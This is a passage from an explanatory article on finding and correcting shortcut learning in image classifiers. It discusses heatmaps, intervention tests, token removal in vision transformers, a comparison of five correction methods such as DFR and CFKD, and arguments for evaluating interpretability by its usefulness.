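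The researchers also tested whether the highlighted pixels matter for learning. For each of 1,000 pairs of training and test images, they kept only some of the training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, trained for one step, and measured the change in loss on the test image.

| Pixels kept | Change in loss, hottest pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
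| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The hottest pixels helped more than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%, so the maps contain some real information about what the network learns from an image. However, the 1,000 pairs share only 50 test pictures, which makes the results less certain than 1,000 independent pairs would. Keeping 10% of the pixels also unexpectedly helped more than keeping 50%, probably because the replaced pixels have effects of their own.

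Bacha and George chose cosine similarity partly because it selects training images that make sense to people, while influence functions often returned odd-looking outliers. But a list of images that looks sensible may still be inaccurate, and so may a heatmap. Bacha and George also didn't test whether people who don't know about the patch would notice it, whether the maps highlight patches that a network ignores, or whether acting on the maps leads to a better network.

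### Testing whether a feature changes the prediction

All these methods suggest possible causes of an error, which a builder can test by changing the suspected feature and running the network again. An invented example shows why a heatmap can't replace this test. Two networks give the same raw scores to an image of a kitchen with stools, and both wrongly predict "dining room". In both, the stools add 1.5 to the "dining room" score, so an accurate heatmap for that class would highlight the stools equally. The builder then paints over the stools in the image.

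| | Score for "dining room" | Score for "kitchen" | Probability of "dining room" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks, original picture | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| Network A, stools painted over | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Network B, stools painted over | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.38 |

The class-activation maps highlight the stools for both networks, but the stools change the prediction only in network B. In network A they raise both scores equally, so collecting more images of kitchens with stools would probably waste money.

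Painting over the stools in one picture isn't enough to show that they caused the mistake. The builder should also paint over an equally large piece of wall, because the paint itself might have changed the prediction. Pasting stools into kitchens that network B recognises would show whether the effect is general. If the network then labels many of them as dining rooms, it has learned to treat stools as a sign of a dining room. To test whether this rule came from the training data, the builder can add 50 kitchens with stools to one copy of the training set and 50 random kitchens to another, then train several networks on each. If only the first set of networks stops making the mistake, the problem was a lack of kitchens with stools. If both improve equally, the training set just had too few kitchens.

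### Removing parts of an image from a vision transformer

Painting over part of an image can create a picture unlike anything in the training set. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) give examples in which a convolutional network recognised a photograph but misclassified it after parts were blacked out. It mistook a corgi for a doormat and a tennis ball for a mousetrap. The network responds to the mask as well as to the loss of information, which researchers call missingness bias.

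Vision transformers, a newer type of network, can avoid this problem. They cut an image into square patches and process each as a separate token, so researchers can leave a token out. Kang and colleagues used a network with 196 tokens per image, removed one token at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. This takes 196 extra runs per image, which is slow for a large dataset but easy for a few suspicious images.

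To look for shortcuts, they divided the largest effect of any token outside the object's bounding box by the largest effect of any token inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the token with the largest effect lies outside the box. Among ImageNet images with high ratios, they found photographs in which the network relied on a watermark. Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest average ratios included pucks, ping-pong balls and space bars. These objects are often so small that the network has to rely on their surroundings, such as the players in a game.

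Grad-CAM was a poor substitute for token removal. Across the three networks, the two methods' ratios had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.33. In another comparison, removing the 20 tokens that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered a standard network's confidence by 0.11 on average, while removing the 20 with the largest individual effects lowered it by 0.20. This comparison is biased towards token removal, because that method picks tokens by the same effect that the test measures.

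Token removal can also miss a cause, a problem similar to the one with near-copies in training data. If a television covers six patches and the network can recognise it from any one of them, removing a single patch changes almost nothing. A builder who suspects the television would need to remove all six together to test it.

A high ratio doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. Some bounding boxes in ImageNet miss part of the object, and it is reasonable to use a keyboard to recognise a space bar. Kang and colleagues say they haven't checked the ratios against known shortcuts. As a partial check, they added noise inside and outside the object and compared the effects. The two methods agreed on whether an image had a ratio above 1 in only 60% to 80% of cases.

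### Correcting a known shortcut

Once tests confirm a shortcut, the ideal repair is to collect images that contradict it, but that may be impossible, for example if a disease is rare. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting a network when data is scarce. Most of its datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, and 98% of the images in at least one class shared the shortcut. Each group that contradicted the shortcut had eight training images and two validation images. In one task, most smiling faces had a bold watermark and most other faces had a faint one.

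Ordinary validation did not reveal that the network relied on a shortcut. On a simple task with coloured squares, the uncorrected network got 97.5% of the validation images right, but only 51.1% of the images in a test set where the shortcut was useless.

The five methods work as follows:

- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, with equally many images from each combination of class and shortcut.
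- **Group DRO** trains the whole network further and gives more weight to the combinations with the highest loss.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes it from every image.
- **RR-ClArC** uses the same direction but trains the network to stop responding to it.
- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** generates slightly altered pictures that change the network's prediction. A teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If only the watermark is different, the picture joins the training set with its original label.

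The first four require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender used the true labels in one round of tests and labels from SpRAy in another. SpRAy is the heatmap-clustering method that had revealed the blue padding on aeroplane pictures. The table shows accuracy averaged over the combinations of class and shortcut. Where a cell has two figures, the first is with true labels and the second with SpRAy labels.

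| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, sex | 76.2 | 76.9 / – | 77.2 / – | 77.1 / – | 78.6 / – | 87.2 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's stain | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
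| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD was best in six of the study's nine settings and second in two, but it didn't help with the stains in the table. The researchers couldn't find out why, partly because only a specialist can judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic.

CFKD's lead would probably be smaller in practice. Delzer and Bender trained a second network on data without the shortcut and used it as the teacher in place of a human expert. This gave CFKD information the other methods lacked, and a real expert would have had to judge about 4,000 altered pictures per dataset. DFR had to reuse images that the network had already memorised, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. Delzer and Bender have also worked on CFKD. An expert with time to judge 4,000 pictures might get better results by finding and labelling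 real images that contradict the shortcut, but the study didn't test this.

Finding the shortcut was often harder than correcting it. SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for the squares, but the researchers got no usable labels for sex in the hair-colour task. In the smiling task, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with bold watermarks, but only 6 of them had one. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand, and they already knew which shortcut they were looking for. Sometimes the clusters reflected a different feature, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images. The bar appeared in only one class, so it may have been a second, unplanned shortcut.

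Choosing among the corrected networks was also difficult because, with only two validation images per rare group, a network could score well by chance. On the follicle data with SpRAy's labels, validation scores for RR-ClArC barely predicted test accuracy, and the chosen network performed worse than the uncorrected one. Someone with few images that contradict a shortcut may therefore do better to keep more of them for validation, even if this leaves fewer for training.

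### What research on explanations should supply

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that research on explaining neural networks needs better criteria for success more than it needs new methods. They would judge an explanation by whether it leads to useful decisions that people wouldn't otherwise have made. The most important criteria are how precisely a study specifies the action and how well it tests the result. By this standard, Training Feature Attribution suggests a fairly clear action, inspecting and changing the training images with the patch, but nobody has tested whether it works. Delzer and Bender measured the corrected networks, but they started from a shortcut they already knew about.

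For debugging image data, the most important missing evidence is whether these methods help users find faults they don't know about. A method that confirms a suspected watermark saves some time, but a builder can also test for a watermark by covering it. Tests should therefore use several kinds of fault, including ones without a clear location, such as blur or a difference in staining, and participants shouldn't know which to expect.

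Evaluations should also include datasets without serious shortcuts and report how often the method raises a false alarm on them. If serious shortcuts are rare, false alarms can outnumber real findings, as they can in a search for label errors. Most heatmap demonstrations don't report this rate, and Orgad and colleagues' checklist doesn't mention false alarms.

Explanations should also connect a region of a test image to a group of training images. Practitioners have asked for groups, and single examples are too noisy to justify collecting new data. Training Feature Attribution provides the region and SpRAy provides the groups, so combining them seems promising. Researchers would still need to test the result by intervention, since both methods can highlight things that don't matter.

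Finally, researchers should judge an explanation method by how well the repaired network performs. They could give builders a mixture of faulty and sound datasets and the same budget for checking and collecting images. Half the builders would get the explanation method, and the other half would get only the images, predictions and confusion matrix. The researchers would then make each repair, train several networks on the repaired dataset, and measure accuracy on images where the planted shortcut doesn't help. Orgad and colleagues similarly ask for comparisons with standard methods from outside the field. For training data, these would include sorting examples by loss and collecting images at random.

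Such trials would be expensive, and researchers disagree about whether usefulness is the right priority. Orgad and colleagues report that David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. Others think AI safety is the only goal that matters, and some of them worry that better explanations will also speed up development of more capable models. Neel Nanda and colleagues favour a pragmatic approach that starts from specific problems and measures progress on substitute tasks. Cynthia Rudin would rather abandon after-the-fact explanations and build models that people can understand directly.

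Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and don't ask every study to be immediately useful. That seems right, but papers that present a method as a debugging tool still need to show that it is useful for debugging. Bau's argument is a good reason to study what a network's feature maps respond to, even without a foreseeable application, but it doesn't justify a hospital discarding X-rays because of a heatmap that nobody has tested on a sound network.
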